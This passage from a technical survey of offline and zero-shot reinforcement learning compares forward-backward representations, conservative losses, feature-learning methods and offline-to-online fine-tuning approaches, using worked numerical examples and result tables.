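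*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found other errors in FB's predicted visits for a two-legged walker trained on RND data. Many predictions were negative, which is impossible for a number of visits, and others had enormous absolute values. The paper attributes these errors to actions missing from the data, a loss that does little to constrain the scale of F and B, and networks that are too simple for the task. Making the original networks larger brought no measurable gain.

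### Two conservative losses

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an established method for offline training on a single task, lowers the values of actions that look better than the recorded ones. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CQL}=\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)+\mathcal{L}_Q$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over actions, D is the dataset, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a state has a recorded action with value 10 and an unrecorded one with value 12. The bracket is then log(e¹⁰ + e¹²) − 10, or about 2.13. Minimizing it lowers the unrecorded value and raises the recorded one, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.88. If the two values were swapped, the magnitude would be only 0.12. The penalty therefore acts mainly where an unrecorded action has the highest estimated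 value.

The value-conservative version of FB replaces Q(s,a) in the bracket with $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$ and averages over random task vectors, so it lowers the values of unrecorded actions for all tasks together. The measure-conservative version uses $F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s_+)$ instead, so it lowers the predicted visits to future states after those actions. This is pessimistic only because the method assumes that rewards are never negative. With a reward of −1 for hitting a wall, predicting fewer visits to the wall would raise the estimated value of an unrecorded action.

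A fixed α gave fragile results, so the researchers adjusted it during training. The penalty shrinks when the bracketed term is below a set budget and grows when it is above. Training took about 12 hours per environment on one GPU, compared with 4 hours for plain FB.

### What caution gains on small datasets

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen tested these methods on 100,000-transition samples from the RND, DIAYN and random datasets of ExORL. The 17 tasks covered four domains: the walker, a four-legged robot, the maze and a robot arm. The agents that collected the data had not pursued any of these tasks, so the scores measure performance on new tasks. As a single-task baseline, they trained CQL separately for each task on relabelled rewards. The table gives interquartile means, which are averages of the middle half of the scores. ExORL scores run up to 1,000, so they are not comparable with the D4RL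 scores.

| Method | ExORL, 100,000 transitions | ExORL, full datasets | D4RL, the dataset's own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 99 | 256 | 5 |
| Measure-conservative FB | 136 | 271 | 28 |
| Value-conservative FB | 148 | 267 | 34 |
| CQL | 128 | not reported | 48 |

On the small datasets, the measure-conservative version scored 37% higher than plain FB, and the value-conservative version scored 49% higher. The paper's text appears to swap the two, since it lists the measure-conservative version at 150% of FB's score and the value-conservative version at 137%.

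Value-conservative FB also beat CQL by 16%, which the researchers call surprising because CQL knew the task in advance and had only one policy to learn. The comparison was not quite even, because CQL used a fixed penalty strength of 0.01 while the FB versions adjusted theirs. Every method's reported scores also come from the training step with the best overall test result, a step that an engineer without access to the environment could not identify.

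More data helped far more than the conservative penalty did. Plain FB's score rose from 99 to 256 when it was trained on the full datasets, and value-conservative FB gained about a third as much without the extra data. The gap between plain and conservative FB narrowed as the RND dataset grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. A larger dataset from the same explorer is more likely to contain the actions that $\pi_z$ selects.

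The penalty helps only when the data are useful. On the small RND sample, value-conservative FB scored 2.5 times as much as plain FB, and on the walker's walking task it raised the score from 184 to 446. On the small random sample, almost every method did poorly. In the maze, FB and both conservative versions scored 0 on the small samples when the goal was in the room diagonally opposite the start, whichever collector gathered the data. Lowering the value of unknown actions stops the agent from choosing them on the basis of overestimates, but it does not show the agent how to reach a distant room.

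The six D4RL datasets, three each for the half-cheetah and walker robots, are narrower in the way that matters most for transfer, because they come from agents that pursued a single reward. Plain FB reached only about 10% of CQL's score on them. The conservative versions did much better but still scored below CQL. On the walker's medium-expert data, for example, FB scored 3, the value-conservative version 82 and CQL 102. The researchers suspect that narrow data require a more careful choice of penalty strength.

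But this test used the same reward the data collectors had pursued. Plain FB could not even recover the recorded behaviour, and a penalty on unfamiliar actions restored much of it. A new task, however, may require those unfamiliar actions. On the corridor expert's log, a strong penalty would help the agent reach cell 5 again but discourage it from trying the way to cell 1. The ExORL tests use new tasks, but their data come from exploration or random actions, so neither experiment trains on data collected for one task and tests on another.

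In further tests on the walker, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen let pre-trained conservative FB agents collect new data while pursuing one task, but performance never rose above its starting level. When they also fixed z to that task while updating the actor, its performance quickly collapsed. They suggest that FB cannot use the narrow experience that comes from pursuing a single task. In a separate test, models pre-trained on the small random dataset learned no faster from RND data than models that started from scratch.

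### Learning values from recorded actions only

A penalty still requires estimates for unrecorded actions so that it can lower them. Zheng and colleagues found that the measure-conservative penalty moved predictions for the walker towards plausible values but left a large bias. Their method, BREEZE, uses only recorded actions to learn a separate value V(s,z) for each state and task. It then uses this value as the target in the part of the loss that trains Q-values.

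Like IQL, BREEZE uses expectile regression to estimate the value of a good recorded action rather than an average one. It weights the squared error more heavily when the estimate, V, is too low than when it is too high. Suppose a state's recorded actions have values 0 and 10, equally often, and the weights are 0.9 when V is too low and 0.1 when it is too high. The best V then satisfies 0.9(10 − V) = 0.1V, which gives 9, while an ordinary average would be 5. The calculation uses only recorded actions.

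BREEZE trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values for the task. Zheng and colleagues report that it performs best or nearly best on ExORL and D4RL's kitchen datasets, including with small samples. The method makes better use of the actions in a log, but like a penalty, it has difficulty when a new task needs an action that the log lacks.

### Features that are too much alike

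FB can also fail when its features do not distinguish states well enough to express a new reward. Suppose states X and Y have features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which point in nearly the same direction. A reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y requires the weights (0.5, 5). Because the second weight is so large, an error of 0.2 in the second component of the successor features changes the estimated value by 1. If the two states had identical features, no weights could assign them different rewards.

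Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues encountered this problem in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* while looking for features that do not depend on a policy. FB learns its features together with $\pi_z$, so a bad estimate for an action missing from the dataset can damage those features. The alternative is to train an encoder φ so that the next state's features can be predicted from the current state's features and the recorded action, which uses only actions in the dataset.

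In the prediction loss, the model starts from $h_0=\phi(s_0)$ and repeatedly applies a learned prediction step to the recorded actions, which gives $h_1$, $h_2$ and so on:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert h_t-\bar\phi(s_t)\rVert^2\right]$$

An encoder that gives every state the same features predicts perfectly but is useless. In the experiments, using a slowly updated copy $\bar\phi$ as the target prevented complete collapse, but the features of different states still became more alike during training. The experiments used RND data, so they show a weakness of the prediction loss but do not establish that narrow data cause it.

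Their method, Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction (RLDP), adds a term that keeps the features spread out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RLDP}=\mathcal{L}_d+\lambda\lVert\Sigma_\phi-I\rVert_F^2,\qquad \Sigma_\phi=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\top}\right]$$

The norm sums the squares of the matrix's entries, and every feature vector has length √d. With d = 2, if every state has the features (√2, 0), then Σ has diagonal entries 2 and 0, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If half of the states have (√2, 0) and the other half (0, √2), then Σ is the identity and the penalty is zero. A weight of λ = 0.01 was enough to stop the rise in similarity, and λ = 1 gave the best average return. FB's own implementation contains a similar term.

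The average in Σ covers only recorded states, so the term can keep those states distinct from each other but has no direct effect on states the behaviour policy never reached.

### A guarantee that still depends on coverage

For predictions one step ahead, Jajoo and colleagues bound how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy π* for a new reward:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{D_\rho(\pi^*,\hat\pi)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{L}}{1-\sqrt{\mathcal{L}/\lambda}}}+\frac{\varepsilon_{act}}{1-\gamma}$$

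J is the expected discounted return, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the RLDP loss. This loss must be below λ. The last term accounts for the actor's failure to pick the best action. The proof assumes that the reward and the learned values are linear in the features.

The factor $D_\rho$ measures coverage mismatch as the root mean square difference, over the data, between the two policies' coverage ratios, the same ratios that define the concentrability coefficient. In the earlier example, a pair takes up 20% of the best policy's visits but only 0.1% of the data. If the learned policy never visits it, this pair alone makes $D_\rho$ at least √(0.001 × 200²), or about 6.3. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, no return can exceed 10. To guarantee a shortfall below 1, the loss would have to be below about 0.0000025, even with a perfect actor. If the pair is missing from the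 data, $D_\rho$ is not finite and there is no guarantee, however well the encoder predicts the recorded transitions.

The researchers tested RLDP on the medium and medium-expert datasets for three D4RL robots, with ten random seeds. They compared it with FB and two other ways to learn features, PSM and HILP. PSM learns the future visits of a fixed set of coded policies. HILP arranges features so that the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other.

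| Dataset | FB | PSM | HILP | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 39.3 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 52.2 | 49.9 | 68.5 | 86.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 43.8 | 33.5 | 52.2 | 44.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 54.6 | 14.6 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
| Walker, medium | 43.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 83.8 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 60.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 | 103.9 |

RLDP had the highest mean on five of the six datasets. Its advantage over HILP was statistically significant on three. The paper also reports a significant advantage over FB on all six, but the hopper's medium results do not support this, because the means differ by about 1 point and the standard deviations across seeds are 13.1 for RLDP and 6.7 for FB.

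All four methods had a term in the policy loss that pulls the agent's actions towards the recorded ones. RLDP needs this term because, although its encoder avoids actions missing from the data, its successor features still train on targets that contain $\pi_z(s')$ once the encoder is fixed. The term may also help explain why FB scored 39 to 60 here, compared with 3 to 12 in the D4RL tests of Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, but the two studies used different implementations, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

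A test of the separate parts suggests that the features do not explain all of the results. Features trained only to be spread out, without predicting the dynamics, scored 95.1 on the walker's medium-expert data, compared with 101.3 for full RLDP. On the half-cheetah, the scores were 51.4 and 88.6, so prediction mattered much more there. Adding FB's loss to RLDP's reduced the score from 75.5 to 49.3 on the hopper and from 101.3 to 27.1 on the walker, but made almost no difference on the half-cheetah. These figures come from four seeds.

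The D4RL tests again used the reward that came with each dataset. An agent that stays close to good recorded behaviour does well under that reward, so the results show that RLDP copes with narrow data on the original task, but not whether it can transfer from narrow data to new tasks. The paper's tests on new tasks used data from the RND explorer, and there RLDP was competitive but not always best. With representations of the same size, RLDP scored 733 to FB's 567 on the quadruped's jumping task, and 334 to FB's 381 on the walker's running task.

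### Choosing tasks to train on

Even with good features, the agent has to practise on some collection of task vectors. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that the usual uniform sampling wastes most of the training. Let $\psi^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted features of a whole episode under policy π. The return for task z is the dot product of $\psi^{\pi}$ and z. If z is a random direction of length 1, then on average over tasks, the variance in return between policies is

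$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of $\psi^{\pi}$ along its principal directions. A robot's body and the laws of physics restrict what it can do, so only a few of these variances may be large. If policies differ along five directions, with a variance of 1 along each, the average variance in return is 0.1 when d = 50 and 0.005 when d = 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn nearly the same return on most random tasks, and errors in the networks can hide the difference.

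Bendib and colleagues derive their tasks from the dataset instead. They cut out stretches of recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features of each stretch and scale the sum to length 1. Of all task vectors of length 1, the resulting vector gives the stretch its highest return, although another trajectory may have a higher return on that task. They then fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and draw training tasks from it.

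The new method raised performance on new tasks by 20% on average across seven ways of learning features and three ExORL robots. Over five seeds, it beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 tests and roughly matched it in the other two. Uniform sampling failed almost completely on the cheetah and the walker when d reached 750, while the new method remained fairly stable up to 1,000. Mixing uniformly sampled tasks back in usually made the results worse.

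The main experiments used RND data, which contain many kinds of behaviour. The researchers point out that tasks requiring rare behaviour may still be underrepresented. A narrow log would make this problem much worse. The corridor expert moves right in every stretch of its log, so every training task would reward moving right, and the agent would never practise reaching a reward at the left end.

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen tested a version of value-conservative FB whose penalty used only task vectors of the form B(s), with s from the dataset. On the 100,000-transition samples it scored 108, compared with 148 for task vectors from FB's usual mixture of random directions and dataset states. This gives some reason for concern that a small dataset may be a poor guide to which tasks matter. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the B(s) vectors represented single states instead of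 stretches of behaviour and affected only the penalty. Nobody has compared the two sampling methods on data from a single task.

### Why good features are not enough

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that offline learning can be infeasible even when the feature problem is completely solved. They study the apparently simpler problem of estimating the value of a given policy. They assume that the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in d known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. The second assumption means that, with features of length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ is 1/d, the largest possible value.

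Under these assumptions, any algorithm needs on the order of

$$(d/2)^H$$

transitions in the worst case to estimate the value to within a constant error with a probability of at least 0.9, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For d = 10 and H = 10, this is about 10 million. For H = 20 it is about 95 trillion. With H = 1, the problem is ordinary regression and a modest amount of data is enough.

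The difficulty is that errors grow at each step. Suppose d = 4 and the data show each feature separately, but the policy visits a pair whose features are (½, ½, ½, ½). If each weight has an error of ε in the same direction, the estimate for that pair is off by 2ε. Bootstrapping can pass this error into the weights for the previous step, where it doubles again. After ten such steps, it is 1,024 times as large. Since random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of transitions, offsetting this growth takes about a million times as much data.

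The theorem also applies to finding a good policy. If an agent starts an episode by choosing between a certain reward of 0.5 and one of these hard problems, it has to know what the hard problem is worth to choose well. The constructions need only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H, so they do not rely on an enormous environment. They are still worst cases, and many practical problems may be easier.

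RLDP's spreading term pushes the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ towards the identity matrix. For features of length √d, this is the same even coverage that the theorem assumes, except that RLDP's features describe states and the theorem's describe state-action pairs. Even coverage is therefore not enough for RLDP's guarantee, which also requires features whose next values are predictable, a stronger condition than having linear Q-functions, and a finite $D_\rho$, which concerns the state-action pairs that the policies visit. Reweighting the data can reduce a mismatch for rare pairs, but not for missing ones, such as steps to the left, which the corridor expert's log doesn't contain.

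## Why value functions trained offline adapt poorly online

A critic trained offline can slow an agent's online learning even when the dataset contains the transitions the task needs. Researchers often call this overfitting to the offline data, a phrase that covers several failures. The critic may be fitted to the wrong reward, its values may be on the wrong scale, or it may predict returns for a policy the agent no longer follows. The networks may also have lost some of their ability to learn. These problems have different remedies, and most experiments on them use the same reward offline and online.

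### Values tied to the old reward

In Wang and colleagues' four-room grid, IQL's values were correct at first but became wrong when the goal moved and stayed wrong, while the successor-representation agent adapted within a few steps.

The five-cell corridor shows how old values can persist. Suppose episodes end at cells 1 and 5, and the reward has moved from cell 5 to cell 1. From the expert's log, the critic has learned a value of 0.9 for stepping right from cell 3 and 1 for stepping right from cell 4. Steps to the left still have their initial value of 0. In the first online episode, a greedy agent walks right to cell 5 and gets no reward. If each update covers half the distance to its target, the value of stepping right from cell 4 falls to 0.5, but the value from cell 3 stays at 0.9 because its target used the old value from cell 4. Over the next three episodes, the value from cell 3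 falls to 0.675, 0.45 and 0.28. After ten episodes it is about 0.01, still higher than the 0 for stepping left, so the agent has never tried a step to the left.

Random exploration would end this deadlock, but corrections to the values would still move back only one step at a time. With successor features, changing the reward weights w changes every value at once.

IQL's loss may add to the delay. IQL estimates state values with the same expectile regression as BREEZE. With weights of 0.9 for underestimates and 0.1 for overestimates, it corrects an overestimate nine times more slowly than an equally large underestimate. After the goal moves, the values around the old goal are too high, so they fall slowly. Wang and colleagues give a more general explanation, that the agent has specialised in one reward. Old transitions can also hinder adaptation if they stay in the agent's memory with their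 original rewards, because part of every batch then trains the critic for the old task.

In larger environments, the methods adapted less well when the tasks differed more. Wang and colleagues trained several offline methods for a million steps, then fine-tuned them for 250,000 steps under a new reward. When a robot arm had to reach a different corner, none of these methods learned a useful policy. When a quadruped switched from walking to rolling, or a walker from walking to flipping, IQL and a related method called AWAC adapted better than CQL and TD3+BC. IQL and AWAC imitate stored actions, giving more weight to those with high values. CQL and TD3+BC adjust the policy directly towards the actions with the highest critic values, which makes them more sensitive to the critic's errors.

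All of these agents had been trained offline for the old task, so the comparison doesn't show whether an untrained agent would have learned the new task faster.

### Values that are too low

A critic can mislead the agent even when the reward stays the same. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied CQL, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data. On a simulated pick-and-place task, CQL's performance collapsed soon after fine-tuning began and recovered only as the critic's values rose to their true range.

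Suppose the offline policy's action in some state has a true value of 10, but pessimistic training has given it an estimated value of 2. The agent explores a worse action with a true value of 5, and an update raises that action's estimate to 4. The policy switches to the worse action because its estimate is now higher, and the agent then needs more experience to recover its original policy.

Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if its values for the learned policy π are at least as high as the true value of some reference policy μ:

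$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_\theta(s,a)\right]\ge V^{\mu}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in the dataset}$$

The reference policy is normally the behaviour policy. If that policy has a value of 6 in the example, a calibrated critic gives the good action a value of at least 6, so an accurate estimate of 5 for the worse action is still lower.

Their method, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes one line of CQL. In the form they use, CQL's penalty is the average value of the policy's actions minus the average value of the recorded actions. Cal-QL replaces each value in the first average with

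$$\max\{V^{\mu}(s),\;Q(s,a)\}$$

Once Q falls below $V^{\mu}$, the maximum of the two stops changing, so the penalty no longer pushes Q down. Adding up the rewards that followed s in the recorded episode gives an estimate of $V^{\mu}(s)$ without bootstrapping.

On 11 navigation and manipulation tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 during fine-tuning, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71 and IQL's from 50 to 69. The gap between Cal-QL and CQL was much wider on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, with CQL falling from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rising from 79 to 99. The offline data for that task consists of only 25 human demonstrations plus recordings of a policy that imitates people.

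Another experiment links the problem to narrow data. The researchers recorded a scripted controller that always steered a simulated four-legged "ant" from the same start to the same goal in a maze. CQL's values were far too low on these data, and its performance dropped when fine-tuning began and never recovered. Cal-QL had no such drop. On a varied dataset from the same kind of maze, the two methods performed about equally well because CQL's values were on roughly the right scale.

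All of these tests fine-tuned the agent on its original task, and Nakamoto and colleagues list changing the task as future work. A new task would raise a problem for calibration because the reference values are computed from the old reward. An engineer could recompute them after relabelling the data with the new reward, but for the corridor expert's log they would all be zero. Calibration would then only keep the penalty from pushing values below zero.

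### When the old data are gone

Cal-QL keeps training on a mixture of old and new data. Training on the old data can take a lot of compute and slow later improvement, so Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without it in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to almost zero and did not recover. Cal-QL also dropped at first and then recovered, but it struggled to improve on its offline performance.

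One explanation is a downward spiral in the critic's values. New experience leads to state-action pairs that are missing from the offline dataset, and pessimistic training has given those pairs low values. Suppose the next pair has a true value of 0.9 but an estimated value of 0.2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for the current pair is 0.18 instead of 0.81, and later updates spread the error to earlier pairs. By the time the values recover, the policy has lost what it learned offline.

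Zhou and colleagues varied the share of offline data in each of Cal-QL's training batches from 0 to 25%. With less offline data, the critic's errors on new experience stayed small, but its errors on the offline dataset grew much larger as it fit itself to recent experience.

Warm-Start RL (WSRL) aims to help value functions trained offline adapt online. The pre-trained policy first acts for 5,000 steps without any updates, which fills the memory with experience from states the agent now visits. Ordinary online learning then starts from the pre-trained policy and critic, without pessimism or offline data. WSRL also uses ten Q-networks, so its results already include any effect of using an ensemble.

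Without the warm-up, WSRL did worse or was much less consistent. Filling the memory with the same number of transitions from the offline dataset also worked less well, which suggests that the warm-up helps because its data match what the agent is about to encounter. WSRL's performance still dipped at the start of fine-tuning, but it recovered quickly.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that inserts a block with pegs into matching holes. Offline training on about 17,000 transitions gave 13 successes in 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, the robot succeeded in all 20. SERL, which had the same offline data in its memory but no pre-trained networks, did not succeed once after 50 minutes. The experiment covered a single task, and the reward did not change.

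### A critic for a policy the agent no longer follows

Low values can also come from the data. If most recorded attempts fail, bootstrapping spreads their low returns to the critic's estimates for earlier states, even without an explicit penalty. The critic may fit the recorded behaviour well but be a poor guide once the policy improves.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, therefore train no critic during the main offline stage. The policy learns only to imitate the recorded actions. A new critic then trains on the offline data for a short warm-up, usually 10,000 updates (about 30 seconds on one GPU), though the hardest set of tasks needed 200,000. The critic helps to train the policy during the warm-up, and online learning then continues with both the offline data and newly collected data.

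One test supports the idea that long training on the offline data causes the bias. When the policy could only imitate during the warm-up, longer warm-ups lowered the critic's average value and generally made later fine-tuning worse. The length of the warm-up made little difference when the critic was also used to improve the policy.

To measure the bias directly, the researchers built a toy problem with 16 states, a bad ending worth −8 and a good ending worth +12. The offline policy nearly always took the shortest route to the bad ending, while the online policy was almost optimal. One critic was first trained on the offline data, while the other started from its random initial weights. Both then received the same 500 online updates. The critic that skipped offline training was closer to the correct values throughout.

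The toy problem favours a fresh critic. Where the offline policy earns close to −8 and the online policy close to +12, the old critic starts about 20 away from the correct value, while a critic that starts near zero is about 12 away. The toy problem also provides a nearly optimal online policy from the start, whereas a real agent has to find one with the help of its critic.

The main experiments used OGBench and Robomimic, two collections of simulated robot tasks. The table shows final success rates for two of the four base methods. Flow Q-learning (FQL) trains a policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour while choosing actions the critic rates highly. QC generates several short sequences of actions that resemble the data, and the critic selects one. The OGBench figures average the paper's scores for five tasks.

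| Tasks | QC, old critic | QC, fresh critic | FQL, old critic | FQL, fresh critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, two cubes | 98% | 99% | 81% | 98% |
| OGBench, three cubes | 62% | 70% | 18% | 23% |
| OGBench, four cubes | 73% | 72% | 10% | 16% |
| OGBench, puzzle | 40% | 66% | 54% | 74% |
| OGBench, scene | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Robomimic, lift | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Robomimic, can | 97% | 97% | 78% | 76% |
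| Robomimic, square | 94% | 94% | 23% | 12% |

The paper's text puts FQL with the old critic below 40% on the puzzle, which does not match its task scores.

The QC columns are a better test of the critic than the FQL columns. QC's action generator learns by imitation with or without a critic, so the two versions of QC differ mainly in the critic. In FQL, removing the critic also changes how the policy learns offline. QC improved clearly on the three-cube and puzzle tasks and hardly changed on the other tasks.

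Discarding the critic can also make the start of online training much worse. On the scene tasks, FQL began at an average of 54% with offline critic training and 7% without it, although both versions ended close to 100%. The lower start would matter on a physical robot, where early failures can cause damage.

### Networks that have become harder to change

A network's plasticity is its ability to keep learning when its training data change. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether long offline training reduces it. They trained IQL on a maze dataset for 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 million steps, with 20 random seeds. The agents had similar scores at the end of offline training, but those trained longer improved less online, and those trained for 1 or 2 million steps hardly improved.

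The researchers measured plasticity indirectly, using the fraction of a network's hidden units that are active, meaning that they give a nonzero output for a typical state. In the policy network, this fraction kept falling after the offline score had levelled off. Policies with a higher fraction improved more online. This is a correlation, and longer training also changed the critic, so the experiment alone does not show which network limited the agent's online improvement.

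REFIT, a proposed remedy, replaces only the policy and carries over the critic from offline training. For 100,000 updates, a new policy network with random initial weights learns to reproduce the old policy's actions, while a random half of its units stay fixed at their starting values. All units can then change during online training.

Across 16 tasks, REFIT raised IQL's total score by 35% and Cal-QL's by 20%. It also helped at every length of offline training in the maze. The critic was inherited in each case, so these gains are better evidence that the policy was part of the problem than the correlation is. REFIT did not help on every task; for example, Cal-QL's score on half-cheetah medium data fell from 65 to 51.

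Restarting the policy also resets how random its actions are, which could help by increasing exploration. Huang and colleagues checked this by copying the old policy's level of randomness into the new network. The total over four tasks barely changed, from 272 to 268.

REFIT reports that transferring the critic to a fresh network in the same way made performance drop sharply at the start of fine-tuning, and suggests that the transfer disturbs the learned values. This is a reason to leave a working critic alone, but REFIT does not show that critics lose plasticity, and we can infer little from this result about a critic that starts afresh and learns from rewards.

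### The case for keeping the critic

Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL with and without the pre-trained critic. It learned faster with the critic in the ant mazes, but the critic made little difference in some other environments. They attribute the difference to the maze datasets' much broader coverage, which produces a better critic. If they are right, there is less reason to keep a critic trained on narrow data.

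de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, argue that the offline critic needs a different shape. When an agent adjusts a continuous action, such as the force on a joint, it follows the slope of the critic's values. In their method, score-matched actor-critic (SMAC), this slope should match the direction in which recorded actions from successful episodes become more common:

$$\nabla_a Q(s,a)\approx\alpha(s)\,\nabla_a\log\pi^{D}(a\mid s)$$

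Here $\pi^{D}$ is the distribution of recorded actions, weighted towards successful episodes, and α(s) is a learned scale. Values then increase towards familiar actions, so the policy has a useful direction to follow instead of a uniformly low estimate. The equation has the same form as the relation between policy and critic at an optimum of soft actor-critic, a common online method.

SMAC's performance did not drop early in fine-tuning on any of six D4RL tasks. On four of them, it reduced regret, the total performance lost during fine-tuning, by 34% to 58% compared with the best alternative.

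De Lara and Shkurti also tested whether more data would prevent the drop for earlier methods. They recorded a policy with a 70% success rate in two environments and enlarged the dataset. The drop persisted even when the data were sufficient to learn an optimal policy, so missing data cannot fully explain it. However, all the recordings came from one policy and may have left out other useful behaviour.

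*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) attributes part of the failure to the policy. Many methods train a policy to imitate the actions stored in memory. Once the offline data are gone, the policy imitates only the agent's own recent actions and loses the other behaviour it had learned. The researchers freeze the imitation model and continue to train the critic from its offline weights. On a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 85% when imitation stopped at the start of fine-tuning and 40% when it continued throughout.

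The frozen model has to represent several ways of acting. Performance collapsed when it was replaced with a simple Gaussian policy, which spreads its actions around a single average. A frozen model also limits what the agent can try. Trained on the corridor expert's log, it would produce only steps to the right, which is harmless for the old task but useless if the reward moves to the left end.

| Study | Critic at the start of fine-tuning | Policy at the start of fine-tuning | Reward |
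|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, IQL in the grid | Inherited | Inherited | Changed |
| Nakamoto and colleagues, Cal-QL | Inherited, with corrected scale | Inherited | Same |
| Zhou and colleagues, WSRL | Inherited | Inherited | Same |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, Critic-Free Pretraining | Fresh, after a short warm-up | Learned mainly by imitation | Same |
| Huang and colleagues, REFIT | Inherited | Fresh network that copies the old policy | Same |
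| de Lara and Shkurti, SMAC | Inherited, with corrected slope | Inherited | Same |
| Islam and colleagues | Inherited | Imitation model frozen | Same |

The papers' results conflict less than their recommendations do. Critic-Free Pretraining beat the ordinary versions of its base methods, but its experiments did not include WSRL or SMAC, which are also designed to prevent the harm an inherited critic can do. Its gains were largest on some OGBench tasks, where successful recordings are rare. Robomimic's demonstrations are all successful, so a critic trained on them should be less pessimistic, and a fresh critic brought no consistent benefit there.

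### Choosing between the old policy and the old data

Whether it is better to keep the pre-trained networks or the offline data also varies between tasks. WSRL, which keeps the networks and discards the data, did much better in a large ant maze than RLPD, which keeps the data and starts with new networks. RLPD did much better on a task where a robot hand moves a ball.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting which fine-tuning approach will work by comparing the pre-trained policy's average return with the average return in the dataset. If the policy is clearly better, fine-tuning should stay close to it, for example with a WSRL-style warm-up. If the dataset is clearly better, the agent should keep replaying the data, and resetting the networks may help. If the two are about equal, either approach should work.

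The rule was tested in 63 cases, one for each combination of 21 datasets and three ways of pre-training, using ten random seeds. Each test compared the best method that relied on the policy with the best method that relied on the data.

| Result of fine-tuning | Policy better than data | About equal | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the policy worked better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
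| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Relying on the data worked better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 cases, or 71%, and predicted the opposite of what happened in only 3. Always choosing the policy would have been right in 27. When the policy and data were about equal, the rule was right in only 2 of 8 cases, although most of the differences there were small.

Measurements of the critic suggest why the rule works. In a typical case where the dataset was better than the policy, training without the old data pushed the critic's error on that data above 1,000, and its values diverged. Where the policy was better, the error peaked around 100 and the values stayed stable. It is therefore safer to train an inherited critic without the old data if offline training has produced a good policy. Otherwise, the old data are worth keeping, and resetting the networks improved on replay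 alone in 13 of 23 cases.

These experiments reset both the policy and the critic, so they do not test Critic-Free Pretraining's combination of an old policy and a new critic. The critic's own values are also a poor basis for the choice. When Li, Ni and colleagues classified the cases using those values instead of actual returns, accuracy fell to 51%, and 30% of the predictions were the opposite of the result.

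The rule assumes that the reward stays the same. To apply it after the reward changes, an engineer would have to relabel the dataset and measure the old policy under the new reward. For the corridor expert, the dataset and the policy would both have a return of zero. Under the rule, they would count as equal and either could anchor fine-tuning, although neither contains a step towards the new goal. Li, Ni and colleagues leave coverage for future work, but it could decide the outcome here.

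Cal-QL, WSRL and SMAC help because they preserve values that are still relevant, but when the reward changed in the four-room grid, the old values pointed to the wrong place. A fresh critic would avoid that error, but from a warm-up on the corridor expert's relabelled log it would learn only that every recorded action is worth zero. Wang and colleagues instead keep the successor representation fixed while the critic and policy adapt to the new reward.

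## How an ensemble of value functions turns disagreement into caution

Wang and colleagues' full method also uses an ensemble. Most work on ensembles in offline reinforcement learning aims more narrowly to stop an agent from choosing actions whose values it has overestimated. CQL does this by lowering the value of any action that looks better than the recorded ones. An agent with several critics can instead lower only the values that the data leave uncertain.

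### Why critics differ where data are missing

Suppose ten critics have the same architecture and train on the same log, but start from different random weights. Training moves all ten outputs for a recorded state-action pair towards a target, so they end up close together. A pair missing from the log has no target, so the different starting weights can leave the outputs far apart. Their spread is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

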